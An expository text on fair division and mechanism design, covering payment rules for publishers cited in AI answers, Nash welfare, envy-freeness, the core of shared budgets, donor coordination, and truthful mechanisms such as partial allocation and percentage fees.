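The choice of game now matters commercially to news publishers. AI systems increasingly answer readers' questions directly, so fewer people click through to the articles that supplied the facts. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying publishers for each "block" an answer uses, where a block is a separate fact or piece of commentary. The same block may appear in many publishers' articles.

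The comparison covers three rules. Equal sharing divides a block's value equally among all the publishers that carried it. First publication gives all of it to whoever published the block first. The "completer" rule treats an incomplete answer as worthless. It adds publishers in a random order and pays only the one whose arrival completes the answer. Suppose an answer uses two facts. W published the first fact before X and Y did, and only Z published the second.

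| Rule | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| First publication | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Completer | 8% | 8% | 8% | 75% |

All three rules are Shapley values. For equal sharing, a group of publishers is worth the fraction of the answer's facts it can supply. For first publication, a group is worth the fraction of the facts that its members published first, so X and Y are null players. For the completer rule, a group is worth everything if it can supply every fact and nothing otherwise, so Z is indispensable, while W, X and Y can replace one another. The four axioms support each rule equally, so a marketplace can't use them to choose.

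Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on news about the war between Iran and the United States. They sampled search queries from one hour on 28 June 2026, and 1,974 of these produced an answer that cited at least one block. The articles came from 1,375 publishers. The researchers classed 137 of these as premium, meaning established outlets with large newsgathering operations. Cited blocks had 22.4 publishers on average, and 27% had just one.

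| Share of payments going to premium publishers | Comparing all collected articles | Comparing only articles retrieved for each query |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 42% | 54% |
| First publication | 46–50% | 53–54% |

The ranges reflect different ways of handling missing publication times. Crediting first publication shifts four to eight points of the total to premium outlets, because they more often report a fact first and others then repeat it.

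The difference nearly vanishes when the system compares only the articles it retrieved for a particular query. In that set, 86% of cited blocks appear to have a single publisher, because the comparison leaves out the other twenty or so. If only one publisher seems to have a fact, that publisher is both the first to report it and the only one to share in its value, so both rules pay it the full amount. The completer rule also gives premium publishers almost the same share as the other two rules do here. A marketplace could therefore negotiate a payment rule and then find that its choice of index had left little difference between the rules. It would also pay premium publishers more than they would get under any of the three rules if all the articles counted.

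Rules that give premium outlets the same total can pay individual publishers very differently. With all articles included, the completer rule and first publication each gave premium outlets about 49.6%, but about a third of the money would have to move between publishers to make the two sets of payments match. First publication paid nothing to 35% of the publishers that carried a cited block. Equal sharing paid all of them, but it paid premium outlets relatively little for news, because an average of 35 publishers carried a cited news fact, compared with fewer than six for a cited piece of commentary.

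Paying for first publication depends on accurate timestamps, and only a third of the premium articles had an exact time. One specialised site rose from 95th place under equal sharing to 4th under first publication, which Mobius and colleagues attribute to filing times that sort early, not to original reporting. Even an exact timestamp shows only who published first, not who did the reporting. Under the completer rule, the original publisher's payment can collapse if one more outlet copies an exclusive fact, and an outlet that words a common fact strangely enough to escape matching may look indispensable. The data cover one heavily reported war, where copying was probably more common than usual, so the gap between rules could be smaller for quieter subjects.

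## Dividing goods and shared budgets: markets, envy and the core

A, B and C all helped earn the money they share, but heirs dividing an estate usually did nothing to create it. Their difficulty is that they value its parts differently. One solution is a market with play money. Each heir gets the same number of tokens, which are worthless afterwards, and prices adjust until the heirs' purchases exactly use up the estate. Economists call the outcome a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) credits the idea to the economist Hal Varian, who wrote about it in 1974.

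### A market with equal tokens

Suppose H and J inherit a vineyard and a meadow and can divide both at any point. Each divides 100 points between the two according to how much they value them, and half the vineyard is worth half its points. Each then gets 100 tokens.

| | Vineyard | Meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Value to H | 80 | 20 |
| Value to J | 60 | 40 |
| Price in tokens | 120 | 80 |
| H buys | 5/6 | nothing |
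| J buys | 1/6 | all of it |

If both properties cost 100 tokens, H and J would each spend everything on the vineyard, so its price rises and the meadow's falls. At 120 for the vineyard and 80 for the meadow, J gets half a point per token from either property and is willing to buy both. H gets more per token from the vineyard and spends all 100 tokens on five sixths of it. J buys the rest of the vineyard for 20 and the meadow for 80. H ends up with 66.7 points and J with 50.

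No other division has a larger product of payoffs. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that the market division maximizes the Nash product when values are linear, as they are here. The result also holds for other *homogeneous* values, meaning that doubling a bundle doubles its worth.

To see why, take any other division and suppose one person's share of it would cost k times their tokens at the market prices. They could have afforded 1/k of that share but chose something else, so 1/k of it is worth no more to them than what they bought, and the full share is worth at most k times what they bought. The total price of the goods equals the total number of tokens, so the values of k for n people add up to at most n. This gives Σᵢ uᵢ/uᵢ∗ ≤ n, which is the percentage test.

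The equal budgets also guarantee envy-freeness, since each person could have bought what anyone else bought. J comes closest to envy, valuing H's part of the vineyard at 50 points, the same as J's own share. Each person could also have bought 1/n of every good, so everyone gets at least 1/n of the value they place on the whole. Giving the vineyard to H and the meadow to J would have raised the total from 116.7 points to 120, but J would have received only 40 and would have envied H.

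J gains nothing over an equal split of both properties, while H gains 16.7. This may seem unfair if each already owns half of each property. Their fallback payoffs would then be 50 each, and the Nash bargaining solution would give H 58.3 and J 56.3. The market with equal tokens corresponds to fallback payoffs of zero, so it suits people who have equal claims on an estate but don't yet own any of it.

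Unequal budgets act as weights. If H has 200 tokens and J has 100, the vineyard's price becomes 200 and the meadow's becomes 100, so H buys the vineyard and J buys the meadow. The proof above still works if each person's percentage change is weighted by their tokens. J now envies H, but still gets at least a third of the total value, matching J's share of the tokens. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) lists a budget, clout in bargaining and priority on a shared computer among the things a weight could represent.

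Cole and his co-authors also describe a large experiment with equal budgets. In the early 1990s, citizens of Czechoslovakia could pay about 35 dollars, a fifth of the average monthly salary, for 1,000 vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 state firms. More than 90% of those eligible took part. They think proportional fairness would have suited the auction well, because it would have produced both a fair allocation and market prices for the firms.

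### Using tokens to divide cash

A sum of money is a single divisible good that everyone values alike, so equal token budgets buy equal amounts, and A, B and C would get 40 each. With 50, 30 and 20 tokens, in proportion to their output, they would get 60, 36 and 24, as under the proportional-to-contribution rule. But proportional fairness with output weights gave them 40, 48 and 32.

The two results differ because net payoffs aren't homogeneous. Doubling B's payment from 36 to 72 would multiply B's net payoff by seven, from 6 to 42. If the group repays costs first and lets people use their tokens only on what is left, the payments match the weighted criterion again.

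A market with equal tokens also gives cautious people a different share than proportional fairness does. F, who valued money at its square root, got only 40 of the 120 under proportional fairness. With equal tokens, F and G would get 60 each, the same split that proportional fairness gives when the group measures payoffs in money. Maximising the product of their utilities has the same effect as giving F half as many tokens as G, because taking the logarithm turns F's square root into a factor of one half.

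Envy-freeness doesn't carry over well to unequal payments. If people compare only the money, only an equal split of the whole sum is envy-free. Payments of 30, 50 and 40 would fail, since A and C would both rather have B's 50. But if taking B's payment also means doing B's work at a cost of 30, all three net 20 in any of the three jobs, so there is no envy.

### Goods that people can't divide

When two heirs want the same piano, one of them will envy the other, and there may be no prices at which a token market clears. Caragiannis and colleagues instead looked for the allocation with the largest product of payoffs, known as *maximum Nash welfare*. If every allocation leaves someone with nothing, every product is zero, so according to *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* the rule first gives something of value to as many people as possible and then maximises the product of their payoffs.

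Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, this allocation is Pareto efficient and *envy-free up to one good*. This means that any envy one person has of another would disappear if we removed some single good from the other's share. This envy condition is much weaker than proportional fairness. In the earlier example of a 60-dollar and a 40-dollar voucher, neither way of handing them out passed the percentage test, but both are envy-free up to one good, because removing the 60-dollar voucher leaves nothing to envy.

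*Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) outlines the proof, which is by contradiction. Suppose H would still envy J after we removed any one good from J's share. That share must then contain a good that H values and that makes up no larger a fraction of the share's value for J than for H. Let t be this good's value to H, b the value of J's whole share to H, and a the value of H's own share to H. Giving H the good multiplies H's payoff by 1 + t/a and J's by at least 1 − t/b. The product of these two factors is more than 1 exactly when a + t < b, which is the envy we assumed. The original allocation therefore didn't have the largest product of payoffs.

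Caragiannis and colleagues developed the method for Spliddit, a website where people divide goods by spreading 1,000 points over them. In January 2016 a user who was dividing an inheritance with three brothers reported an odd result from the site's previous method. When three people each put 200 points on each of five goods, it gave one person three goods and the others one each.

With five equal goods and three people, Spliddit's old method couldn't avoid envy, so it guaranteed each person only the *maximin share*, which is what they could secure by sorting the goods into three bundles and taking the worst one. In this case that is a single good. The method then maximised the total value, which was the same for every allocation, so it could give one person three goods and the others one each. Maximum Nash welfare maximises the product of the values instead. It gives two people two goods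 each and the third person one, because 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1. Spliddit adopted it in May 2016.

Maximum Nash welfare guarantees each of three people only half of their maximin share, and the fraction falls as the group grows. But across 1,281 real divisions recorded on Spliddit, it gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95% of the time and never gave anyone less than three quarters of it.

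Finding the allocation is *NP-hard*, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. Even so, Caragiannis and colleagues' program for Spliddit handled 50 people and 150 goods in less than 30 seconds. Faster methods that only approximate the largest product may lose the envy guarantee. In *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2017) instead search directly for an allocation that is Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good. Their algorithm is fast when the values are not too large, and they also use it to get within a factor of 1.45 of the largest Nash welfare.

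Other rules that maximise a function of the payoffs can't match this guarantee. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, proved that no such rule can guarantee envy-freeness up to even two goods, or fifty, if the function is continuous and always rises when anyone's payoff does. Suppose two people share 1,000 identical tickets, worth 2 each to one person and 1 each to the other. Envy-freeness up to fifty tickets means neither person can get more than 525. Maximising the total payoff breaks this limit by giving all the tickets to the person who values them more, and equalising payoffs breaks it by giving about two-thirds to the other.

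As the number of tickets grows, fifty becomes negligible, so the rule must favour equal numbers of tickets whatever they are worth to each person. The function must therefore never increase when percentage gains and losses cancel out, and only functions of the product have this property. Celine and her co-authors note an exception to the theorem when all values are whole numbers, because a different rule, maximum harmonic welfare, is then also envy-free up to one good.

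When a budget is paid out in whole dollars, the dollars are like identical tickets, so this guarantee requires nearly equal payments. The theorem is therefore a good argument for using the Nash product among heirs with equal claims, but it doesn't help a group that wants to pay members according to their contributions.

### The core of a shared budget

When a town builds a park, residents share it rather than divide it, so their payoffs all depend on the same spending plan. Such a plan is in the *core* if no group could take a share of the budget proportional to its size and spend it in a way that makes some members better off and none worse off. In revenue sharing, a group's claim depends on what it could earn on its own, but here it depends only on the group's size.

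Suppose 100 residents have a budget of 100,000 dollars. Sixty of them care only about a playground and forty only about a library. Maximising the total payoff would mean spending everything on the playground, although the forty could have funded a library with their 40,000-dollar share. Equal payoffs would require 50,000 dollars for each project, although the sixty could have spent their 60,000 on the playground. The Nash product is largest with 60,000 for the playground and 40,000 for the library, which is the only plan in the core.

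Suppose the town could also spend money on a park, where each dollar is worth 70% as much to every resident as a dollar spent on their favourite project. Spending the whole budget on the park is as good for everyone as spending 70,000 dollars on their favourite, which is more than either 60,000 or 40,000. Spending everything on the park now maximizes the Nash product. If the town switched everything to the playground, sixty people would gain 43% and forty would lose 100%, so the percentage changes would add up to a negative number across the residents.

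When payoffs are linear, a plan that passes the percentage test is in the core. Suppose s of the n residents could use their s/n share of the budget to fund another plan that left none of them worse off and at least one better off. If the town spent the whole budget on that plan, each of them would get at least n/s times their current payoff, and at least one would get more. The ratios uᵢ/uᵢ∗ for those residents alone would then add up to more than n, which the test rules out.

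This result also has a market version. In 1970 Duncan Foley studied a market for shared goods in which each person has their own prices, set so that everyone wants to buy the same plan. In its review of the theory, *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) shows that for linear payoffs the plans this market produces are exactly the proportionally fair ones.

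### Donors who pool their money

Under Italy's *cinque per mille* programme, taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation of their choice. In 2017 more than 10 million people took part, and organisations received more than 300 million euros. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2021) points out that letting each person name only one organisation wastes an opportunity. Suppose P likes a food bank and a clinic equally, and Q likes the clinic and a library equally. If P gives 100 to the food bank and Q gives 100 to the library, each sees 100 go to a cause they support. If both gave to the clinic instead, each would see 200.

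Brandl and colleagues propose a rule that maximises the Nash product, weighting each donor by their contribution. These weights are easier to justify than those in a bonus pool, because they are the sums people put in. But pooling is voluntary, so the rule must also make joining worthwhile. If donors either approve or disapprove of each project, an extra dollar from a donor always raises spending on the projects they approve by at least a dollar. The rule also never spends a donor's money on a project that is worth nothing to them.

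Donors are harder to keep in the pool when they like some approved projects more than others. Suppose P and Q each contribute 100, and P values only the food bank, at 1 point per dollar. Q gets 1 point per dollar given to the food bank and 3 per dollar given to the clinic. Maximising total points would send all 200 to the clinic and leave P with nothing. Maximising the Nash product sends 150 to the food bank and 50 to the clinic, which gives P 150 points and Q 300. P's 100 goes to the food bank, and Q's 100 is split equally between the two projects.

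Donors can reach this plan without a central organiser if each repeatedly divides their money among the projects in proportion to the benefit they got from each in the last round. If the projects start with 100 each, a quarter of Q's benefit comes from the food bank, so Q gives it 25 in the next round, which brings its total to 125. The total then rises to 136, then 141, and eventually settles at 150.

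Joining the pool raises Q's payoff from 100 to 300, but Q would get 400 by staying out and sending 100 straight to the clinic, because P's 100 would still go to the food bank. Brandl and colleagues prove only that contributing beats a use of the money worth as little to the donor as their least-preferred acceptable project. They also prove that no Pareto efficient rule can guarantee that contributing beats the donor's favourite use of the money. The pool therefore works best when people can't take their money elsewhere, as with a tax scheme, or when they care about all their approved projects about equally. Donors may also gain by misreporting what they like.

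With linear payoffs, a donor who likes two charities equally doesn't mind if one gets nothing. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that donors want their charities funded in fixed ratios, so a donor's payoff depends on the charity with the least funding relative to its share. Suppose P gives 900 and supports a food bank, a shelter and a clinic equally, while Q gives 100 and supports the clinic and a library equally.

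| Method | Food bank | Shelter | Clinic | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each donor splits their own money equally | 300 | 300 | 350 | 50 |
| Nash product, linear payoffs | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Nash product, fixed ratios | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 |

In the last row, P gives 300 to each of three charities and Q gives everything to the library, since P has already funded the clinic. Neither could do better by moving their own money. Brandt and colleagues proved that there is always exactly one such equilibrium and that it maximises the Nash product weighted by contributions. Donors can't gain by misreporting their preferences, even as a group.

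The rule can also help causes with few supporters. Suppose ten donors give 30 each. Each wants a charity for a common disease to get twice as much as a charity for a rare disease, and each picks a different rare disease. If they act separately, the common-disease charity gets 200 and each rare-disease charity gets 10. Under the coordinated rule, they get 50 and 25, the 2:1 ratio every donor wanted.

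### When every option does harm

Some shared decisions only impose costs, as when an electricity company that is short of power has to choose which neighbourhoods to cut off and when. Cookson and colleagues consider a reversed percentage test, in which a division of costs passes if moving to any other feasible division would change people's costs by percentages that sum to zero or more.

Suppose H and J share one divisible chore. An equal split passes the reversed test, since any change raises one person's burden by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. But giving the whole chore to H also passes, because any other division would raise J's burden from zero, which counts as an infinite percentage increase.

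Maximising the product of gains protects everyone, because the product is zero if anyone gets nothing. Minimising the product of costs would be even worse than using the reversed test. That product is zero as soon as one person bears no cost, so the rule would always let somebody off, however much the others suffer. Maximising the product of costs doesn't work either, because it gives chores to the people who mind them most.

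For ordinary chores, a simple fix is to require that everyone bear some cost. The proportionally fair divisions are then exactly the outcomes of a market in which everyone must earn the same number of tokens by doing chores. There may be several such outcomes with different costs, whereas proportionally fair payoffs are unique when people divide gains.

The fix can fail for shared harms. Suppose one power line serves two neighbourhoods, another serves one, and the company must always keep one of the lines off. The only rota that passes and imposes some cost on everyone cuts the line with two neighbourhoods two thirds of the time. Cutting that line all the time would raise two neighbourhoods' costs by 50% each and lower the other's by 100%, so the percentage changes add up to zero. If that line served nine neighbourhoods instead of two, it would be off 90% of the time, so larger groups would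 suffer more.

Cookson and colleagues propose measuring how much harm each person avoids compared with their worst outcome, then maximising the product of these amounts. Under this rule, the line with two neighbourhoods is off only a third of the time. The rule guarantees a version of the core in which each group controls its proportional part of the decision and assumes the worst about the rest. But it can do badly with ordinary chores, where it may leave someone with more than 1/n of the burden they would bear by doing all of them. It is still not known whether any rule works well in both settings.

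Part of the difficulty comes from a version of Nash's independence axiom. Suppose one option costs H 1 and J nothing, and another costs J 1 and H nothing. By symmetry, they should toss a coin, for an expected cost of 0.5 each. Now replace the option that hurts only J with one that costs both 0.5 for certain. This adds no new combinations of costs, so the axiom requires them to keep costs of 0.5 each. That outcome is the best available to H and the worst available to J. Cookson and colleagues proved that any rule that satisfies both symmetry and this axiom sometimes denies people even a weak minimum share, which here would limit J's expected cost to 0.25.

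A group that shares a payment faces the same kind of problem when the client pays too little, as when A, B and C spent 60 and received 48. A lost dollar is equally bad for each of them, so if each must bear some of the loss of 12, the reversed test picks the equal-losses division. Without that requirement, the test would also allow a division in which B bears the whole 12.

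## Misreported costs and values

The payments and divisions worked out so far assume that everyone reports their costs and values truthfully. Under most of the rules, somebody would do better by lying.

### Overstating a cost

Suppose A's cost is 10 but A reports 16. With equal weights and no fallbacks, the reported costs add up to 66, which leaves a surplus of 54, and A's payment rises from 30 to 34. The group reimburses A for 6 that A never spent, while A's share of the surplus falls by only 2. In a group of n people with equal weights, each dollar of overstated cost raises a payment by 1 − 1/n dollars, so the gain from lying grows with the size of the group. Inventing an outside offer has the same effect if the group counts fallback payoffs.

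With unequal weights, the gain per dollar of overstated cost is 1 minus the person's share of the total weight, so people with smaller weights gain more by overstating their costs. Under output weights of 50, 30 and 20, A gains 50 cents for each overstated dollar, B gains 70 cents and C gains 80 cents.

When several people exaggerate, their lies partly cancel out. This table uses equal weights and no fallbacks.

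| Reported costs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| A adds 6 | 34 | 48 | 38 |
| B and C add 6 each | 26 | 52 | 42 |
| Everyone adds 6 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone adds 20% | 28 | 52 | 40 |

A person gains only by exaggerating their costs by more than the average. If everyone adds the same amount, nobody gains, but anyone who stops exaggerating loses 4. If everyone adds the same percentage, money moves towards whoever has the highest costs.

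Exaggerated costs can also lead a group to refuse profitable work. With a budget of 75 and true costs of 60, the job would leave 15 to share. If each of the three members adds 6 to their cost, the reported costs come to 78 and the job appears to lose money.

If everyone takes part whatever they report, a person whose payment depends on their own reported cost will report whichever cost brings the largest payment. A truthful rule must therefore pay a person the same amount whatever cost they report. The proportionally fair formula can't do this because it starts by repaying each person's own cost, so the group needs evidence of costs besides people's reports.

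Receipts can verify claims for materials and travel. For time, the group can check some claims at random. If a caught member repays the gain and also pays a fine equal to the overstated amount, then in a group of three, a member gains 67 cents per overstated dollar when nobody checks the claim and loses a dollar when somebody does. Checking 40% of claims is enough to make lying unprofitable on average. Doubling the fine lowers the required share to 25%.

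Standard rates remove the incentive to misreport, because a person's report no longer affects their payment. The rates should come from outside the group, though. If A and C set the rate for B's job, they each gain 33 cents for every dollar they cut from it.

### Lying about the value of goods

Heirs have no costs to inflate, but they can misreport how much they value each asset. In the market with equal tokens, H valued the vineyard at 80 and the meadow at 20, J valued them at 60 and 40, and honest reports gave H 66.7 points and J 50. If J claims to value the vineyard at 75 and the meadow at 25, the vineyard's price rises from 120 tokens to 150 and the meadow's falls from 80 to 50. H can now buy only two thirds of the vineyard with 100 tokens. J gets the other third and the whole meadow, so by their true values J rises to 60 points and H falls to 53.3.

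This example proves that no truthful mechanism without payments can always produce the proportionally fair division. Each pair of reports here has only one such division, so any mechanism that always chooses it gives J 50 points for telling the truth and 60 for lying. Cole and colleagues note that two people and two goods are enough to rule out such a mechanism.

Truthfulness is easy to achieve if efficiency doesn't matter. For example, cutting both properties in half gives each heir 50 points whatever they report, and neither envies the other. *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints* (2026) shows that truthfulness, Pareto efficiency and a form of envy-freeness are still incompatible when there are limits on what each person can receive, although it has positive results for each pair of them. It is not known whether a truthful and fair mechanism exists for three or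 more people in that setting.

### How much a lie can gain

J can do slightly better than 60 by reporting almost the same values as H. This is J's best lie, and it brings J nearly 62.5 points, a gain of 25%. Once J does this, H gets about 50 and can't improve on that with any report.

When a rule divides divisible goods by maximising the Nash product, a person can at most double their payoff by lying. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, proved that the same limit holds for dividing a cake or a piece of land, where people can also misreport where the parts they like begin and end.

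The damage is also limited if everybody lies. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) considers the outcomes in which nobody can gain by changing only their own report. When values are linear, the geometric mean of the payoffs (the nth root of their product) in any such outcome is at least half of the largest possible. For H and J it falls by only 3%, from 57.7 to 55.9, but H gets a quarter less than if both had reported honestly, and J gets a quarter more.

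A profitable lie also requires knowing what others want. Suppose H actually values the vineyard at 70 and the meadow at 30. Honesty would still give J 50 points, but claiming 75 and 25 would now make J appear to care more about the vineyard than H does. J would spend all 100 tokens on five sevenths of it and get only 42.9 points. Siblings may know each other's tastes well enough to avoid this mistake, but strangers probably don't.

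When goods can't be divided, uncertainty about other people's values does less to discourage lying. *Getting More by Knowing Less* (Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people know only the probabilities of other people's values. Maximising the Nash product still gives some people a reason to lie. If people's beliefs treat all the goods alike, a version of taking turns makes honest reporting each person's best choice on average, and the result is envy-free up to one good.

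### Throwing part of the goods away

Cole and colleagues designed a mechanism that is truthful for divisible goods and stays within a fixed fraction of the fair division. They call it the *partial allocation* mechanism, and it has three steps:

1. Find the proportionally fair division from everyone's reports.
2. For each person, find the proportionally fair division among the others as if that person were absent.
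3. Give each person only a fraction of their fair bundle and discard the rest. The fraction is the product of the others' payoffs in step 1 divided by the product of their payoffs in step 2.

| | H | J |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in the fair division | 66.7 | 50 |
| The other heir's payoff in the fair division | 50 | 66.7 |
| The other heir's payoff if this person is absent | 100 | 100 |
| Fraction of the bundle this person keeps | 1/2 | 2/3 |
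| Final payoff | 33.3 | 33.3 |

J can no longer gain by reporting 75 and 25. That lie would still raise the value of J's bundle to 60, but it would cut H's payoff to 53.3, so J would keep only 53.3% of the bundle and end up with 32 points.

The general proof starts from a person's final payoff, which is their fair payoff times the fraction they keep. This equals the product of everybody's payoffs in step 1, including their own, divided by the product of the others' payoffs in step 2. Their report doesn't affect the divisor, because step 2 leaves them out. They therefore do best when the mechanism maximizes the step 1 product calculated with their true values, which it does if they report truthfully.

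To see how much people can lose, suppose n people with equal weights share a single good. Each gets 1/n of it in the fair division, and if one of them were absent, each of the others would get 1/(n − 1). One person's presence therefore multiplies each of the n − 1 other payoffs by (n − 1)/n, and the fraction that person keeps is

((n − 1)/n)^(n−1).

| People | Fraction each keeps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
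| 3 | 4/9 |
| 10 | 0.387 |
| Very many | 1/e ≈ 0.368 |

With equal weights, nobody keeps a smaller fraction than this. Moving from the fair division to the one without person i removes 100% of i's payoff, so by the percentage test the others' percentage gains can add up to at most 100%. The product of their payoffs grows most when they share that 100% equally, as happens with a single good. It then grows by a factor of (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1), which is always below e. The mechanism therefore guarantees everyone at least 1/e, about 37%, of their proportionally fair payoff.

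H and J lose too much in exchange for honest reporting, since cutting both properties in half would have given each of them 50 points instead of 33.3. The mechanism is more useful when tastes differ sharply. If H valued the vineyard at 90 and the meadow at 10, and J valued them the other way round, each would have a fair payoff of 90 and would keep 90% of it, or 81 points, compared with 50 from an equal split of both properties.

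The mechanism doesn't work for A, B and C because it requires homogeneous values, and their net payoffs aren't homogeneous. If B kept only four ninths of a payment of 50, B would receive about 22 after spending 30.

### The limit for any truthful mechanism

Cole and colleagues also proved that no truthful mechanism can guarantee each of n people more than (n + 1)/2n of their fair payoff. This limit is 3/4 for two people and approaches 1/2 as the group grows.

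Suppose two people, R and S, divide 202 goods. S values one good at 201 and each of the others at 1, while R values every good at 1. The fair division gives S that one good and R the other 201. A mechanism that guarantees a fraction ρ of the fair payoff must give R about a fraction ρ of those 201 goods on average, and so at least about a fraction ρ of some good among them.

Now suppose that R secretly values this particular good at 201. The fair division would give R and S their favourites and 100 other goods each, for payoffs of 301. But R could still claim to like everything equally, and would then get about 201ρ from the favourite and 200ρ from the rest. A truthful mechanism therefore has to give R at least about 401ρ for an honest report, and the same goes for S. They can't both get more than 301, so 401ρ can be at most about 301, and ρ at most about 3/4.

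The partial allocation mechanism does not reach these limits. When people have equal weights, Cole and colleagues put the best possible guarantee between 50% and 75% for two people and between 37% and 50% for very large groups.

Stronger guarantees are possible in special cases. When there are only two goods, a mechanism in *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2018) gives everyone the same fraction of their fair payoff, at least n/(n + 1). Another works well when many people compete for each good, as in the Czechoslovak share auction. It gives everyone one token and raises the prices of goods that too many people want, until it can match each person to a single good that offers them the most value per token. Each person then gets as much of that good as one token buys. If every good would cost at least 20 tokens in the fair division, everyone gets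 at least 20/21, or about 95%, of their fair payoff.

### Tolerating small gains from lying

A group could also accept a rule that leaves some incentive to lie. Bei, Tao and colleagues adjusted the partial allocation mechanism to produce a range of compromises. For any number c from 0 to 1, their version for divisible goods limits the payoff from lying to 2^(1−c) times the honest payoff and guarantees everyone at least e^(−c) of their fair payoff. It ranges from the Nash rule at c = 0 to partial allocation at c = 1. At c = 1/2, nobody can gain more than 41% by lying, and everyone gets at least 61% of their fair payoff. No deterministic mechanism with the same limit on lying can guarantee more than 71%.

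Those guarantees cover the worst case, and a mechanism tuned to typical cases may waste less. *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (2025) uses a learned mechanism, RPF-Net, to divide resources among people who each have a limited demand for them. The paper treats a large Nash product and resistance to lying as competing goals, since the ordinary proportionally fair rule maximizes the Nash product but is vulnerable to lying. A mechanism tuned to typical cases suits repeated allocations, such as sharing computing capacity inside a firm, better than a single division of an estate, because good and bad results can average out over time.

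### Charging a percentage

Discarding goods serves the same purpose as payments in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the best-known truthful mechanism. VCG chooses the option with the largest total value and charges each person the amount by which their presence lowers the others' total. A person's payoff is then the total value of the chosen option minus a number they can't influence, so they want the mechanism to find the true maximum.

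The partial allocation mechanism is VCG applied to the logarithms of payoffs. Each person's charge is the amount by which their presence lowers the sum of the others' log payoffs. Subtracting this charge from the person's own log payoff reduces the payoff itself by a fraction, so the mechanism collects the charge by discarding that fraction of the person's bundle.

When people can pay money, there is no need to destroy anything. Dobzinski, Oren and Vondrák (2023), in *Fairness and Incentive Compatibility via Percentage Fees*, proposed charging each person a percentage of the value they get, as a lawyer might charge a share of the client's compensation. The percentage is

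1 − (product of the others' values under the chosen option) / (largest product the others could have had).

Suppose a town has two pitches for food trucks, one in the square and one in the park, and two owners, K and L. The table gives their profits.

| | K | L | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K in the square, L in the park | 100 | 20 | 120 | 2,000 |
| K in the park, L in the square | 40 | 60 | 100 | 2,400 |

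The product of the two profits is larger with L in the square. K pays no fee, because L already has the better pitch. L pays 60% of its profit, because its presence cuts K's profit from 100 to 40, and so keeps 24 of its 60. If K claimed that the square was worth 200, K would get it but would owe two thirds of its profit, because L's profit would fall from 60 to 20. K would then keep only 33.3 instead of 40. The VCG mechanism would put K in the square and charge it a fixed 40.

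Dobzinski and colleagues also proved a converse. If people's values can be any positive numbers and the mechanism can reach at least three outcomes, then every truthful rule with percentage fees maximises a weighted Nash product, possibly multiplied by a fixed factor for each option. The proof takes logarithms, which turn percentage fees into ordinary ones. It then applies Roberts's 1979 theorem that, for unrestricted values, truthful rules with ordinary fees maximise a weighted sum of values plus a constant for each option. Undoing the logarithms turns the sum into a product.

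Nash's axioms and the percentage test both lead to the Nash product, but neither accounts for misreporting. When fees are fixed and goods are indivisible, no truthful mechanism can guarantee even a small fraction of the largest Nash product.

A drawback of percentage fees is that whoever collects them must be able to verify what the chosen option is worth to each person, although not what the other options would have been worth. The town would need to see L's accounts for the square. A later version of the paper gives sharecropping as a case where even this is unnecessary, because a landowner who takes a fifth of the crop doesn't need to know its price.

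The other drawback is that the rule maximises the product of values before fees. After fees, K and L keep 40 and 24, a product of 960. With K in the square, L in the park and no fees, they would keep 100 and 20, a product of 2,000. The town can't refund the fees, because then they would no longer deter misreporting. Dobzinski et al. argue that people commonly judge the fairness of an allocation by the goods alone, ignoring how much money anyone has. That may be reasonable for land reform, but it would be a strange way to judge how colleagues divide money.

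It also doesn't help when A, B and C have hidden costs. Only someone who knows B's true cost can calculate a percentage of B's net payoff, and that person could put the true cost into the formula directly.

### Bidding for shares

Kelly's users choose their own weights by deciding how much to pay. On a single link, each user's share of the capacity equals their share of the total payments. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, note that economists call this arrangement a raffle and have studied it as a way of raising money for charity.

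Kelly's result about total benefit assumes that users take the price as given. A large user may notice that bidding more raises the price of the capacity they would have got anyway, and so bid less.

Suppose the whole link is worth 100 to one large user, who values each part of it equally, and 50 to each of many tiny users. If the large user ignored their effect on the price, they would bid 100 and get the whole link. They do better by taking that effect into account. If the tiny users' bids total 25, a large user who bids w pays w and gets a share of w/(w + 25). The best bid is 25, which wins half the link, worth 50, for a net gain of 25. All the bids then total 50, which is the price of the whole link. At that price the tiny users neither gain nor lose by bidding, so they have no reason to change their total either.

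The half that goes to the large user is worth 50 and the half that goes to the crowd is worth 25, for a total of 75 instead of 100. This is the worst case, because Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that users who anticipate their effect on the price always achieve at least three quarters of the largest possible total value. The same bound holds for whole networks if users bid separately for each link.

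The 25% limit assumes a fixed capacity. If the operator can carry more traffic at a higher cost, *The Case of Elastic Supply* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2018) puts the largest loss at about 34% of total benefit minus cost. Neither figure measures fairness. In the example, the large user raises its net gain from 0 to 25 by holding back, which cuts the seller's income from 100 to 50.

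## When the split changes how much people contribute

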